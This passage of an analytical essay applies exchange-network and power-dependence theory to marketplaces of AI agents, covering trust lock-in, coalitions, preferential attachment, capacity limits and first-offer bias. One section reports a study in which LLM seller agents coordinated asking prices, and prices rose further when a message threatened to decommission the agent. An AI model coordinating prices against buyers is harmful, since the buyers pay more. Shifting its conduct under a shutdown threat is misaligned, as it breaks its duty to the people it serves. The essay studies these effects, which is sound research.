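If the client sometimes ignores its trust and picks a supplier at random, the neglected supplier gets slightly more deals than its trust alone would bring. The suppliers' shares eventually become equal, but this can take a very long time. Suppose one pick in ten is random and A holds 80 percent of the trust after 20 deals. On average, A will still hold about 65 percent after 20,000 deals. If half the picks are random, A falls to 65 percent in fewer than 100 deals. Random picks are also expensive for a client that has to pay to open each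 new supplier.

Forgetting tends to lock the client in to one supplier, even though it erases A's early luck. Suppose trust fades by 10 percent with each deal before the new unit is added. Total trust then levels off at about 10 units, and A's deals keep renewing its share while B's fades. Once B holds only 1 percent of the trust, its chances in the following rounds are 1 percent, 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on, as long as A keeps getting the deals. These add up to 10 percent, so B will probably never trade with this client again. Skyrms and Pemantle found that discounting the past in this way traps an agent with a single partner. The same could happen to an AI agent whose older records drop out of its context. If it also explores, it will still have favourites, but they will eventually change.

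A similar split can occur between whole markets. *Emergence of Cooperative Long-term Market Loyalty in Double Auction Markets* (Alorić, Sollich and colleagues, 2015) models traders who choose where to trade based on past returns. When their choices follow those returns closely enough, the traders divide into groups that stay loyal to one market or another.

The trust model leaves out prices, which a favoured supplier may be tempted to raise. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* notes that a seller with loyal buyers in the Marseille fish market has a reason to charge more, but higher prices take away the buyers' reason to be loyal. Ellouze and Fernandez (2023), in *Dynamics of buyer populations in fresh product markets*, describe a similar check on success in wholesale markets such as Rungis, near Paris. Buyers start with their regular sellers but also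 look for better offers elsewhere. They expect a merchant with many customers to bargain less and one with few to make itself more attractive.

How much a favoured supplier can charge depends on how much the client would lose by leaving. In the two-supplier example, a client that compares its options will leave if the incumbent tries to keep more than 0.2, but this limit doesn't apply if the client never asks the other supplier for a price.

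### Why people stay with a partner

Loyalty serves no purpose in the trust model because both suppliers are equally good, but it can be sensible when quality is uncertain. In *The Emergence of Exchange Structures*, Kollock (1994) had people trade in two experimental markets. In one they knew the true value of the goods, and in the other they learned it only after negotiating. *The Emergence of Trust Networks under Uncertainty* (Cheshire and Cook, 2004) reports that people in the uncertain market were more likely to form commitments, staying with partners who had been honest about their goods instead of trying strangers who might have been more profitable.

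In *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe tested whether people would give up money to avoid strangers. Participants could stay with their present partner or enter a pool of unknown ones, where the expected return was always higher. According to Cheshire and Cook, participants were willing to give up sizeable sums to reduce the risk of being exploited. People with little general trust in others stayed with their partner more often than trusting people. Yamagishi, Watabe and colleagues (1996) had found the same difference in *Trust and commitment under social uncertainty*.

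In the two-supplier model, the counterpart of general trust is how much trust the client gives a supplier it has never used. If each supplier starts with ten units of trust instead of one, early luck matters much less, and the chance that one of them ends up with over three quarters of the trade falls from a half to under 2 percent. Whoever sets an agent's default trust in strangers therefore affects how concentrated its trade becomes.

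People also stay with a partner because repeated deals create good feelings, especially between equally powerful partners, and an AI agent may lack such feelings. In the experiments by Lawler and Yoon, committed partners also gave each other small gifts and invested in joint ventures. Lawler (2010) adds in *Relational Cohesion Theory* that the feelings create commitment only if people attribute them to the relationship. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a separate process in which repeated deals make a partner more predictable. An AI agent with a record of past deliveries could become committed this way without any feelings. If it can become committed only this way, its loyalty should depend on how uncertain quality is, not on whether the two sides are equally powerful.

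Marketplace rules also affect how much partners trust each other. *Risk and trust in social exchange* reports stronger trust between people who did favours for each other than between people who negotiated binding deals, because partners can prove trustworthy only when someone takes a risk on them. A platform that enforces every agreement gives agents fewer chances to prove trustworthy, but it also makes trust less necessary.

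In *How Do Reputation Systems Affect Commitment and Social Cohesion in Economic Exchange?*, Strahringer and Corten found that public ratings slightly reduced trade between strangers in a laboratory market. Participants could trade with anyone, one partner at a time, and could break an agreement after making it. Strahringer and Corten had expected ratings to weaken commitment, since ratings let a client judge a stranger by other people's experience.

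Ratings are also less useful when traders can change their names. Cheshire and Cook describe an experiment by Yamagishi and Matsuda in which dishonest traders escaped bad ratings by starting again under a new name. Good ratings worked better than bad ones in the long run, because traders didn't want to lose them. If an AI agent can register again as easily, a client has reason to be suspicious of any supplier without a record. Checking such a supplier takes more effort, which protects the incumbent.

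### When commitment shields a weak agent and when it locks it in

Commitment helps a weak agent if its partner would lose more by leaving than it would, and hurts the agent if it would lose more than its partner. For example, suppose a supplier that could get 0.2 elsewhere and a client that could get 0.6 are negotiating a deal worth 1. Nash's rule gives the supplier 0.3. The table shows the results if either or both had to pay 0.2 to leave.

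| Who would pay 0.2 to leave | Supplier gets | Client gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The client | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The supplier | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A client that has put a lot into testing its supplier's work, and would have to test a replacement, is in the second row. The supplier is in the third row if it has adapted its software to this one client, or if only that client can see its good record. If the supplier could take its ratings elsewhere, it could leave more easily and would get better terms even if it stayed.

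A relationship that protects an agent now can later keep it from better deals. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* argues that commitment turns from an asset into a liability as the opportunities a person gives up become more valuable, and that trust in strangers helps people leave. Suppose the supplier in the third row could now get 0.8 from a new client, or 0.6 after paying 0.2 to leave. Its present client can also get 0.6 elsewhere. They should part, because a deal worth 1 can't give both of them 0.6. A supplier agent that never looks for other clients would stay and keep accepting 0.2.

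Commitment also doesn't help weak agents outside the relationship. In the first example, the incumbent supplier keeps 0.1 because the client would have to pay to replace it, while an identical supplier gets nothing. If switching were free and the client had no favourite, each supplier could expect about half the deals, though on very poor terms. Once the client is committed to one supplier, the other gets no deals.

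## What happens when agents change partners, form coalitions and build the network themselves?

A supplier that earns almost nothing from a powerful client has a reason to look for another client. If it finds one, the network changes and a prediction based on the old network no longer applies. Participants in most laboratory experiments couldn't seek new partners because the researchers had fixed the links. *Social Theory Should Be a Structural Prior for Agentic AI* (Ng, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) argues that models of interacting AI agents should assume that behaviour and network evolve together.

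Emerson expected an imbalance of power to set off changes that reduce it. Preferential attachment, an idea from network science, implies instead that well-connected actors attract still more links, so a small lead grows.

### Four ways to reduce an imbalance

Emerson derived four "balancing operations" from his definition of dependence. If B depends on A more than A depends on B, the imbalance can shrink only if B wants A's goods less, B finds other sources of them, A comes to want more from B, or A loses its other sources of what B offers.

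In the three-actor line C–A–B, A is a client with one job per round, and B and C are suppliers. Every link is worth 1, and A takes everything. If B loses interest and a deal between A and B becomes worth only 0.6, A's outside option falls to 0.6. A then trades with C, and they split the remaining 0.4 equally, so A gets 0.8 and C gets 0.2. B still gets nothing, but its loss of interest has raised C's share from 0 to 0.2.

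Emerson expected the weaker side to give A status, which can mean anything from prestige to money, to make A want more from the relationship. Prestige is useful because many people value it highly and the giver loses little by granting it. An AI agent may have no use for prestige, but its user might value priority service. If B adds priority service worth 0.2 to A, without losing anything itself, their deal is worth 1.2. C will still offer A all of a deal worth 1, so A and B split the extra 0.2 equally, which gives A 1.1 and B 0.1.

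The other two operations change who can deal with whom. The table shows what each original actor gets in the balanced outcome. The triangle has no stable outcome, so its figures are instead averages over many rounds, assuming that each actor misses out equally often and the two that trade split equally.

| Change | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: C–A–B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B finds a new partner, D: C–A–B–D | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
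| B and C each find a new partner: E–C–A–B–D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C can trade with each other: a triangle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B and C bargain as one actor and share equally | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If only B finds a new partner, C benefits without doing anything, because A now has to offer more to lure B away from that partner. If both B and C find new partners, the five actors form a line with A in the weak middle position. B and C then take everything, leaving nothing for A or the newcomers. The imbalance has moved to other relationships. As Emerson wrote, lengthening a network balances some relations but not the network as a whole.

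Emerson also expected networks to "tend to achieve closure", as when B and C start trading directly with each other and so each gain an alternative to A. He distinguished this from a coalition, in which B and C face A together as a single actor. The distinction matters in a marketplace because two suppliers of the same service usually have nothing to sell each other, so they can form a coalition but can't close the network by trading.

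A weakness of this part of the theory is that Emerson didn't say which operation would occur. He thought it depended on the circumstances, so almost anything a weak actor does in response can count as support for the theory. It is also unclear who would carry out the operations in an agent marketplace. How much a job matters to a supplier agent depends on its user's goals, which the agent usually can't change, and the agent may not look for new clients unless instructed to.

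### Coalitions of the weak

The best evidence for balancing comes from coalition experiments. In 1984, Cook and Gillmore gave three people links of unequal value, which made one stronger, and let the two weaker ones combine. Neuhofer and colleagues report that the weaker players formed coalitions, and more often when the imbalance was more severe. The coalition and the strong player then divided the profits almost equally, in line with the last row of the table.

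Members of a coalition have a reason to cheat. With 24 points to divide, B and C together get 12, or 6 each. If C breaks away and offers A 13, C keeps 11. B can then offer 14, and the bidding starts again.

With more weak players, someone can also stay outside the coalition and benefit when it holds firm. Simpson and Macy (2001) allowed this and expected coalitions to fall apart if they had more members than necessary, but these coalitions lasted. Members may have stayed because each expected others to leave, which would have made their own membership necessary.

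Simpson and Willer (2005) added penalties that removed the incentive to free-ride. In negatively connected networks, coalitions then raised the weak players' earnings substantially and left the strong player with less than half. Coalitions made no difference in positively connected networks, where A can deal with both B and C, so B and C have no bidding war to stop. Strong actors also have little to gain from combining. In the five-actor line E–C–A–B–D, for example, B and C already take everything without coordinating.

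Coalitions may be harder to form in a large marketplace. Walker and Willer (2014) found that people were more likely to form them in small networks than in large ones, and more likely when they believed the other weak players approved. AI agents can exchange messages with little effort, which might help many of them combine, but each would still have to trust the others not to undercut it.

### AI sellers that coordinate their prices

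*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI sellers would collude if they could talk. Five sellers and five buyers, all AI agents, spent 30 rounds trading metal in lots. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. In ten of the sessions, but not in ten others, sellers could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The sellers' instructions told them to maximise profit but didn't suggest colluding.

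Sellers who could talk asked for higher prices, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. A second model, which rated the sellers' private reasoning, also found more signs of coordination. But it isn't clear that talking earned them more. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) |
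| Sellers' total profit | $451 (381 to 521) | $613 (385 to 919) |

The ranges overlap in both rows, so chance could explain either difference. If the averages are right, sellers who could talk made fewer deals, roughly 43 out of a possible 150, compared with 79 for sellers who couldn't. These counts come from dividing total profit by the average profit per lot.

The sellers were trying to raise prices. They were not a coalition of the weak, because they had no imbalance to correct. With five agents on each side and every buyer able to reach every seller, everyone can trade, and any common price from $80 to $100 is stable. The sellers also never became a single actor in Emerson's sense, because each still set its own price.

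The $90 price is the equal split, which is just one of many stable prices, but Agrawal and colleagues treat it as the competitive price and a higher one as a sign of collusion. When the network doesn't determine the price, instructions can. In another version, the seller's chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission the agent if its profit margins were poor. The average price rose to $96.26, with a range of $95.84 to $96.60, although the links and values had not changed.

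An experimenter could test whether AI sellers collude because they are weak by varying the number of sellers. With six sellers and five buyers, one seller can't make a sale, so the price should fall towards $80 unless the sellers coordinate. With four sellers and five buyers, the price should rise towards $100 even if the sellers never communicate. If sellers collude because they are weak, as people formed coalitions in Cook and Gillmore's experiment, they should coordinate much more when there are six of them than when there are four.

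### Networks that AI agents build

In the standard model of preferential attachment, proposed by Barabási and Albert in 1999, the probability that a newcomer links to an actor is proportional to the number of links that actor already has. An actor with ten links is ten times as likely to get the next one as an actor with one link. Trust has a similar effect within a single relationship, because a client that grows to trust its regular supplier is more likely to use it again.

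*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) studies networks that AI agents form while they answer questions or debate. Each agent has only part of the evidence and needs information from others. A network starts with four unconnected agents, two of each type. The types differ in model, assigned role or both. At each step, a program called the administrator arranges three meetings. In a quarter of the steps, a newcomer approaches existing agents. In another quarter, existing agents approach a newcomer, and in the rest, existing agents approach one another.

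The approaching agent writes a paragraph about why it would be a useful collaborator, and the other agent accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it decides how many tokens and extra rounds of discussion, and how much reasoning effort, to give the link. These three amounts make up the link's weight. The administrator then rescales the weights so that every step adds the same total weight to the network.

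Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure a type's influence by dividing its outgoing weight by its incoming weight. A type has high influence when others accept a lot of its information and it accepts little of theirs. They call it a glass-ceiling effect when the less influential type is at least as capable as the other.

They predict the long run with a mean-field model, which follows the average for each type instead of individual agents. Let Θ(t) be a type's share of all the weight after t steps, and Δ(t+1) its share of the weight added in the next step. Then

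Θ(t+1) = Θ(t) + [Δ(t+1) − Θ(t)]/(t + 1)

The share rises if the type does better in the latest step than it has on average so far, but each step moves it less than the one before. The expected value of Δ depends on the current share through a function F, so the share settles where F(Θ) = Θ. Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that if F always brings two different shares closer together, there is only one such point and the network approaches it whatever happens early on. In the two-supplier trust model, by contrast, luck in the first few deals could settle the shares at any level.

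Zhang and Krishnamurthy fitted the model to the agents' own decisions, then compared its predictions with 100 steps of network growth. The average error was about 10 percent for a pair of GPT models and 11 percent for a pair of Gemini models. The paper describes networks of 100 agents, but the default settings, which add a newcomer in half of the 100 steps, would produce about 54.

When the types differed only in their model, the one with the stronger model usually gained more influence. For example, GPT-4.1 agents gained more than GPT-4.1-mini agents, and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents gained more than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents. Among agents with the same model, explainers gained more influence than verifiers, and in debates, proponents gained more than opponents. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy gave the stronger Gemini model to the verifiers and opponents, the explainers and proponents still gained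 more influence, even with the weaker model.

Which agents become central affects what agents across the network believe. Correct answers spread over five rounds of communication when reliable agents were central, but false claims spread when unreliable agents were.

### How much of the concentration is built in

The agents did not choose whom to meet. The administrator did, and it favoured the type that already had more weight. When it needed an existing agent to receive an approach, the chance that it picked one of type R was

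(R's incoming weight + 1.5 × number of R agents) / (all incoming weight + 1.5 × number of agents)

After 100 steps, the total incoming weight is 300, and about 54 agents add another 81. Past weight therefore determines 79 percent of a type's exposure, with the rest determined by headcount. The administrator used the same kind of rule, based on outgoing weight, to choose which existing agents would make an approach.

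In a simplified version of the process, agents give R twice as much weight per meeting as B, and the two types are equally numerous. With equal exposure, R would end up with 67 percent of the weight. If 80 percent of exposure instead follows past weight, roughly the long-run figure under these settings, R ends up with 90 percent. The effect would be smaller in the full process, because newcomers take part in half the steps regardless of past weight.

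If agents had no preference between the types, the same rule would leave each type with 50 percent. The agents' decisions therefore determine which type leads, and the rule makes the lead larger.

The evidence that agents prefer well-connected partners is weaker still. Once the administrator had picked a type, it chose among the agents of that type at random, so an agent's links didn't increase its exposure. In the published prompts, the receiving agent learns the sender's model, role, evidence and pitch, but not how many links it has, so it can't favour senders for being well connected. Zhang and Krishnamurthy point out that a few agents ended up with many links, but agents that join early have more time to collect them, even if everyone chooses at random.

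The agents did prefer certain models and roles, but even this has more than one explanation. The prompts named the sender's model, so an agent may have responded to the name rather than the quality of the pitch. People also respond to labels. Neuhofer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Thye led participants to believe that their partner had higher or lower status than they did. High-status participants earned more, and status could even make up for a weak position. Swapping the model names in the prompts would show whether AI agents respond to labels too.

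The result for roles may partly reflect how Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure influence, which is by the ratio of outgoing to incoming weight. Explainers give out information, while verifiers take it in and check it, so an explainer's role is likely to give it a high ratio. A high ratio therefore doesn't show that verifiers need explainers more than explainers need verifiers.

### When agents can see who is popular

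In *Network Formation and Dynamics among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) provide better evidence that AI agents prefer popular partners. They grew networks to 200 agents by adding one at a time. Each newcomer saw who was already linked to whom and chose one agent to link to, and no rule gave popular agents more exposure. All four models chose well-connected agents more often than they would have by chance. GPT-3.5 had the weakest preference, while newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked the most connected agent, which produced star-shaped networks.

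The preference was usually weaker when agents had other information. In a second test, models chose new contacts for people in real networks, including the Facebook networks of three American universities. The models could now see personal characteristics, and similarity mattered most. For GPT-4o mini in one university's network, the estimated standardised effect was 2.13 for similarity and 0.34 for the number of links. In a company's network, the same model preferred people who were different (−0.85) and well connected (1.38), probably because employees gain more from knowing managers. A business agent choosing a supplier may be closer to the company case.

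Papachristou and Yuan also compared the models with people. They asked about 100 people to imagine making friends at college and another 103 to imagine making contacts at work. Each person chose one of three candidates after seeing how similar each candidate was to them, how many links the candidate had and how many contacts the two shared. The models answered the same questions. People and models ranked the three considerations in the same order of importance, but the models' answers varied much less.

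That uniformity could make AI networks more concentrated than human ones even if the average preference is the same. When people disagree about who is the best partner, their links spread out, but a thousand agents built on one model may all choose the same partner. The models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may weigh the considerations differently.

### Reciprocity without a price

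If AI agents prefer popular partners, a network can become more unequal, but Emerson's balancing operations might still limit this. Chen and colleagues report support for power-dependence theory in a simulation of edge computing, where many machines near the users share the work. They simulated 64 agents built on DeepSeek-R1 in nine runs of 150 rounds each. After each interaction, the model raised or lowered the strength of the relationship by up to three points on a scale from −100 to 100.

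Chen and colleagues define agent u's dependence on agent v as the share of u's total outgoing relationship strength that goes to v. Across 2,726 links in the final networks, a link was much less likely to run in both directions when the two agents depended on each other unequally. With the estimated coefficient of −32.9, a rise in the difference in dependence from 2 to 10 percentage points would cut the odds of a two-way link by about 93 percent.

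Much of this result could come from how the difference in dependence is calculated. Suppose u puts 10 percent of its strength into v. If v has no link back to u, v's dependence on u is zero and the difference is 10 points. If v puts 8 percent into u, the difference is 2 points. A missing return link tends to make the two shares less equal, so inequality will appear to predict the missing link. Measuring dependence halfway through the simulation and reciprocity at the end would be a fairer test.

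Even then, the test would leave out most of Emerson's idea. An agent that puts 90 percent of its strength into one partner may have ten others available, so in Emerson's terms it may hardly depend on that partner. Reciprocity also doesn't show who gets the better terms. Every deal in the three-actor line is a two-way exchange, yet the middle actor takes nearly everything.

The simulation provides more evidence about closure. Agents that shared a partner at the start were more likely to form a direct link than in random networks where each agent kept the same number of links. Papachristou and Yuan found the same tendency in their models. Emerson expected this change in the line C–A–B, where a link between B and C weakens A. But B and C might link because they have much in common, or because a shared partner brings them together. If they were trying to escape dependence on A, closure should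 happen most often where the shared partner has been getting the best terms, but neither experiment had terms to compare.

### When a hub has exchange power

A hub is an actor with many more links than most. Its links give it exchange power only if its partners lack other sources. Suppose a hub seller is linked to ten buyers, every link is worth 1, and each agent can make one deal per round. Some buyers are captive, meaning they have no other seller. Each of the others is also linked to a second seller, who has no other buyer. The table gives the hub's share in the balanced outcome.

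| Captive buyers, out of ten | Hub's share of its deal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 or more | 1 |

The hub has ten links whether there are zero, one or two captive buyers. With none, 11 sellers compete for ten buyers. One seller can't trade, so competition drives every seller's share to zero, including the hub's. The hub is in the same position as the middle actor in the five-actor line, but with ten partners instead of two. With one captive buyer, everyone can trade, and the hub does as well as a middle actor in the four-actor line. With two captive buyers, at least one buyer can't trade, and the captives bid against each other until the hub takes everything.

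Preferential attachment gives a hub this power if it also leaves agents with no other partner. Each newcomer in Papachristou and Yuan's growing networks chose only one partner, so an agent that joined a star was linked only to the hub. If those links had been for trade, with one deal per round, the hub could have taken nearly all the gain from each deal. A newcomer avoids this if it also keeps a link to a second supplier that has time to serve it.

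Balancing can undo the advantage quickly. If one of two captive buyers finds a seller of its own, its share rises from 0 to 2/3. The hub's share falls to 2/3, and the remaining captive gets 1/3 without doing anything. If the remaining captive also finds a seller of its own, the hub gets nothing. A hub's power can therefore depend on whether its last few captives look for alternatives, and on how good those alternatives are. Molm, Peterson and Takahashi found in 2001 that more valuable alternatives gave people more power, and that this tended to make up for the alternatives being harder to get.

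A hub that can serve everyone gains by making more deals. If it sells copies of a data set to ten captive buyers, they no longer compete, and Nash's rule splits each deal equally. The hub then earns half of each of ten deals, or 5 per round, instead of all of one deal, or 1. The central agents in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks are closer to this case, because they can give the same information to many others. Their advantage is that they reach many agents, and without a price we can't tell whether they could also have demanded better terms.

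## What happens when the exchange rules are not fixed?

The hub with ten captive buyers loses its power over them once it can serve all ten, even though its links stay the same. Researchers kept the rules fixed in laboratory experiments, but in an agent marketplace the number of deals an agent can handle may change from hour to hour, and the platform's operator can change how agents agree on terms, whose offer arrives first and who assigns the work.

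### Two deals instead of one

In the three-actor line A–B–C, B gets 1 and the ends get nothing if each actor can make only one deal per round. If B can make two deals, it trades with both A and C. Every link then carries a deal, so no actor has an alternative, and Nash's rule splits each deal equally. A and C get 1/2 each. B gets 1/2 from each of them, so its total is still 1, although it no longer has power over either partner.

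To cover other networks, Farczadi, Georgiou and Könemann (2013), in *Network bargaining with general capacities*, give each actor a capacity, the largest number of deals it can make at once. An actor i can look for an outside option with any neighbour j it isn't already trading with. What it could get there depends on whether j has room for another deal:

if j has a free slot: w(ij)

if j is full: w(ij) − j's smallest share from its present deals

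A full neighbour must drop a deal to take a new one, and it would drop the one that gives it the least. An actor's outside option is the largest of these amounts, or 0 if none is positive. An outcome is stable if every actor gets at least its outside option from each of its deals, and no actor with a free slot could gain by filling it. The balance condition is the same as before, applied to every deal.

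Farczadi and colleagues prove that a balanced outcome exists if and only if a stable one does, as Kleinberg and Tardos had proved for networks with one deal per actor. They also give an efficient way to calculate a balanced outcome, by converting the network into one where each actor makes only one deal.

The table shows how a second deal changes the five-actor line A–B–C–D–E.

| Position | One deal each | Two deals each |
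|---|---|---|
| Ends (A and E) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Next to the ends (B and D) | 1 | 1 |
| Middle (C) | 0 | 1 |

C rises from the bottom to the top when every actor has room for all its partners. Each actor then earns half the total value of its links, so the best position is the one whose links have the highest total value. The number of links, which was a poor guide to power under the one-exchange rule, now predicts earnings exactly. The triangle, which has no stable outcome when each actor can make only one deal, becomes stable when each can make two. All three actors then trade with one another and earn 1 each.

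These results assume that each actor wants every deal it can make. A client that needs one job done will buy it once, even if its software could handle many suppliers. If B in the three-actor line is such a client, A and C still compete for the job and B still takes everything.

Giving suppliers more capacity can reverse the result. In the market with two sellers and three buyers, the sellers took the whole gain because each had time for only one deal. If each seller has time for two, there are four slots for three buyers, so one slot always stays empty. The seller with the empty slot would accept any price above its cost, and the other seller has to match it. The buyers then take the whole gain, although the links are unchanged.

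### When limits bring exclusion back

Software is easy to copy, but running it takes computing power that is limited. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) calls the computing capacity available to agents strictly scarce and treats sharing it among users as a central problem. A supplier agent that can serve ten clients on a quiet day may have room for only two on a busy one.

The exact size of the shortage has a surprising effect on a hub seller with ten captive buyers, each wanting one deal worth 1.

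| Deals the hub can make | Hub's share of each deal | Hub's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 5 |

If the hub makes only nine deals, one of the ten buyers goes without and would pay nearly 1 for a place, so the others have to pay that much too. If it makes ten, every buyer is served and none has to outbid another. The hub would therefore earn more by refusing to serve the tenth buyer. It would have trouble keeping to that refusal, though, because the tenth buyer would offer nearly 1 for a slot that costs the hub nothing to provide. Buyers therefore have more reason to believe a limit set by the hub's hardware than one it has only announced.

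The jump from 5 to 9 also requires that excluding one buyer moves every price. Suppose buyers react as the suppliers did in the earlier three-actor example, offering three points more after missing out and one point less after a deal. When the hub serves nine, one offer goes up by three and nine go down by one, so offers fall overall. They rise only if the hub serves seven or fewer. These step sizes are invented, but the example shows that occasional exclusion may have little effect on agents that learn from their own recent results. There is also little laboratory evidence on capacity. GPI-R's predictions were least accurate for the one network in Emanuelson's experiment where some people could make two deals.

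Exclusion affects prices only if those who miss out can offer more. *LLM eBay* (2026), a design for a marketplace in fine-tuned language models, normally lets any number of buyers reuse a provider's model. In a test with limited capacity, the platform served the buyers with the most to gain first, and the rest had to fine-tune a basic model themselves. The market's score for savings on fine-tuning was 71.6 percent without limits. It fell to 63.3 percent when each provider could serve roughly its equal share of the buyers, and to 38.1 percent when each could serve half that. The platform's order of service determined which buyers missed out, so they could not bid more to be served.

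Agents can also keep behaving as if capacity were short after it has recovered. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studies agents that choose between two services. One has two places, and the other has either none or six and stays open once it has recovered. A lottery decides who gets in. A rejected agent can't tell whether the service was closed or it lost the lottery, and groups underuse the extra capacity even when they share evidence of it. Agents that keep crowding into the smaller service would exclude one another while places in the larger one stay empty.

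A limited budget differs from limited computing power because the number of deals it allows depends on the price. A buyer with $60 can afford two data sets at $30 each but only one at $35, so two suppliers become rivals when the price rises to $35. The theory of general capacities can't represent this, since it fixes each actor's capacity before bargaining begins.

### Binding deals and unpriced favours

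All these calculations assume that partners agree on a split before they trade. People often do things for one another without agreeing on what they will get in return, which sociologists call reciprocal exchange. In *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999) compared this with negotiated exchange in a laboratory experiment. They predicted that people would use their power less in reciprocal exchange, and that having other partners available would affect power differently in the two forms. The results supported the reasoning behind the theory, but only some of its specific predictions.

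An example shows why the form of exchange could matter. In the three-actor line, suppose B can do one favour per round, A and C can each do B a favour every round, and each favour is worth 10 to whoever receives it. If B alternates between them, it receives 20 per round while A and C average 5 each, so B does much better than either of them even without bargaining. But A and C can't bid against each other, because neither can make a favour conditional on getting one back. To get a better ratio, B has to return fewer favours, and then A or C may stop helping. In a negotiated exchange, B could improve its ratio just by accepting the better offer.

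Paid delegation between AI agents is mostly negotiated. In *Magentic Marketplace*, for example, agents accept a proposal with a stated price by paying it. But a price may not cover everything. A client that pays for a report can't easily specify how many tokens the supplier should spend checking it, so this effort is closer to a favour that the client may reward with more work. Unpaid help between agents is fully reciprocal, as when the agents in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks decided how many tokens and how much effort to give one another.

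Strong-power predictions should therefore apply best to jobs with an agreed price and easily checked results. Reciprocal exchange also depends on memory, because a supplier has no reason to do a favour for a client that will have forgotten it by the next task.

### When the fastest supplier wins

In the standard laboratory experiment, time pressure came from a shared deadline. Reaction time did not matter in the double auction that Struski and colleagues ran with AI traders, because the program picked the next trader at random from those who had not yet made a deal. But in *Magentic Marketplace*, messages arrive as businesses send them, and an assistant can pay as soon as it has one proposal.

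Bansal and colleagues ran this simulation with building contractors as well as restaurants, and in a smaller version with 33 customers and 99 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extra features, such as parking, and a purchase was worth nothing unless it included all of them. The assistants were instructed to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. Businesses could compete only through their descriptions, their answers and their proposals.

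In a separate test of the order in which proposals arrived, assistants chose the first one 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5. The 10- to 30-fold advantage of speed over quality that Bansal and colleagues report likewise compares how often assistants chose early and late proposals. It doesn't measure how much worse an early proposal could be before an assistant would wait for another.

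When a client needs one job done and has two identical suppliers, both suppliers get 0 in the balanced outcome. But if the client accepts the first proposal that meets its needs, the faster supplier gets every job. It can also charge any price the client finds acceptable, because the client hasn't seen another. The slower supplier can win jobs only by becoming faster, not by cutting its price, because the client never reads its offer.

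The size of the advantage depends on how regular the response times are. If one supplier always replies in 2 seconds and the other always takes 2.1, the first gets all the jobs. If delays instead vary randomly, following the exponential distribution that often describes waiting times, a supplier's chance of being first is its average speed divided by the sum of all the suppliers' average speeds. A supplier that is on average twice as fast as its only rival gets two thirds of the jobs. With nine rivals, each half as fast, it gets about 18 percent and each rival gets about 9 percent.

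A supplier can buy this kind of advantage. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) describes a substantial premium on response speed, citing Nvidia's $20 billion licensing agreement with Groq, which makes specialised low-delay chips, and a faster mode that Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4.6. If the faster of two suppliers expects to earn 0.5 per job, both have reason to spend up to 0.5 per job on speed. They would then spend much of the gain on competing with each other, without lowering the client's price.

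A more capable model may even be at a disadvantage if it takes longer to think. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) tested models in contests that ran first in turns and then in real time. The models that led when they had unlimited time to think lost their advantage in real time, where the best performers reasoned well and acted quickly. So a firm that moves its supplier agent to a stronger but slower model could negotiate better and still lose most of its customers.

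### Do newer models still take the first offer?

The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones are better at comparing options shown together. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels, with prices and features listed side by side, and swapped the order of each list. Five models, all small, chose the first hotel 88 to 100 percent of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the differences between the hotels, though two almost ignored price.

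Order can still affect which tool an agent chooses when nothing else distinguishes the options. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), several models chose the first of two neutrally described tools in 80 to 97 percent of trials, while Claude chose the first in 21 percent and chose the second more often.

The 2025 bias may therefore come less from poor comparison than from stopping too early. An example in *MemoryArena* (2026) supports this. GPT-5-mini bought the first suitable face moisturiser it opened, for $19.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash went back to the list and found a better match for $13.45. Sonnet 4.5 is one of the models that had always taken the first proposal in some of the marketplace tests. There it had to wait for offers that might never come, whereas in the shop it could see other products to open.

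Newer models can still stop searching early. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol, set to high reasoning, a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages. When the shop was neutral, the model bought the best product for its user in 90 percent of attempts. When the shop promoted other products, it failed in all 50 attempts and never looked beyond the first page. In a smaller shop that also promoted other products, more reasoning raised its success from 51.7 to 90 percent. In the large shop, success rose from zero to 80 percent when the agent had to fix the user's aims before browsing and check its decision before buying. These experiments varied how prominent products were, not how fast sellers replied, but an agent that stops at the first acceptable option is vulnerable to both.

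Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests whether a buyer's agent bargains with a single seller. GPT-4.1 was careless in 95 percent of these negotiations. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually followed a sensible process but gave the seller nearly all the gain. The seller's opening price was always more than the buyer could pay, so no agent had to decide whether to take an acceptable first offer, and none could wait for a second seller.

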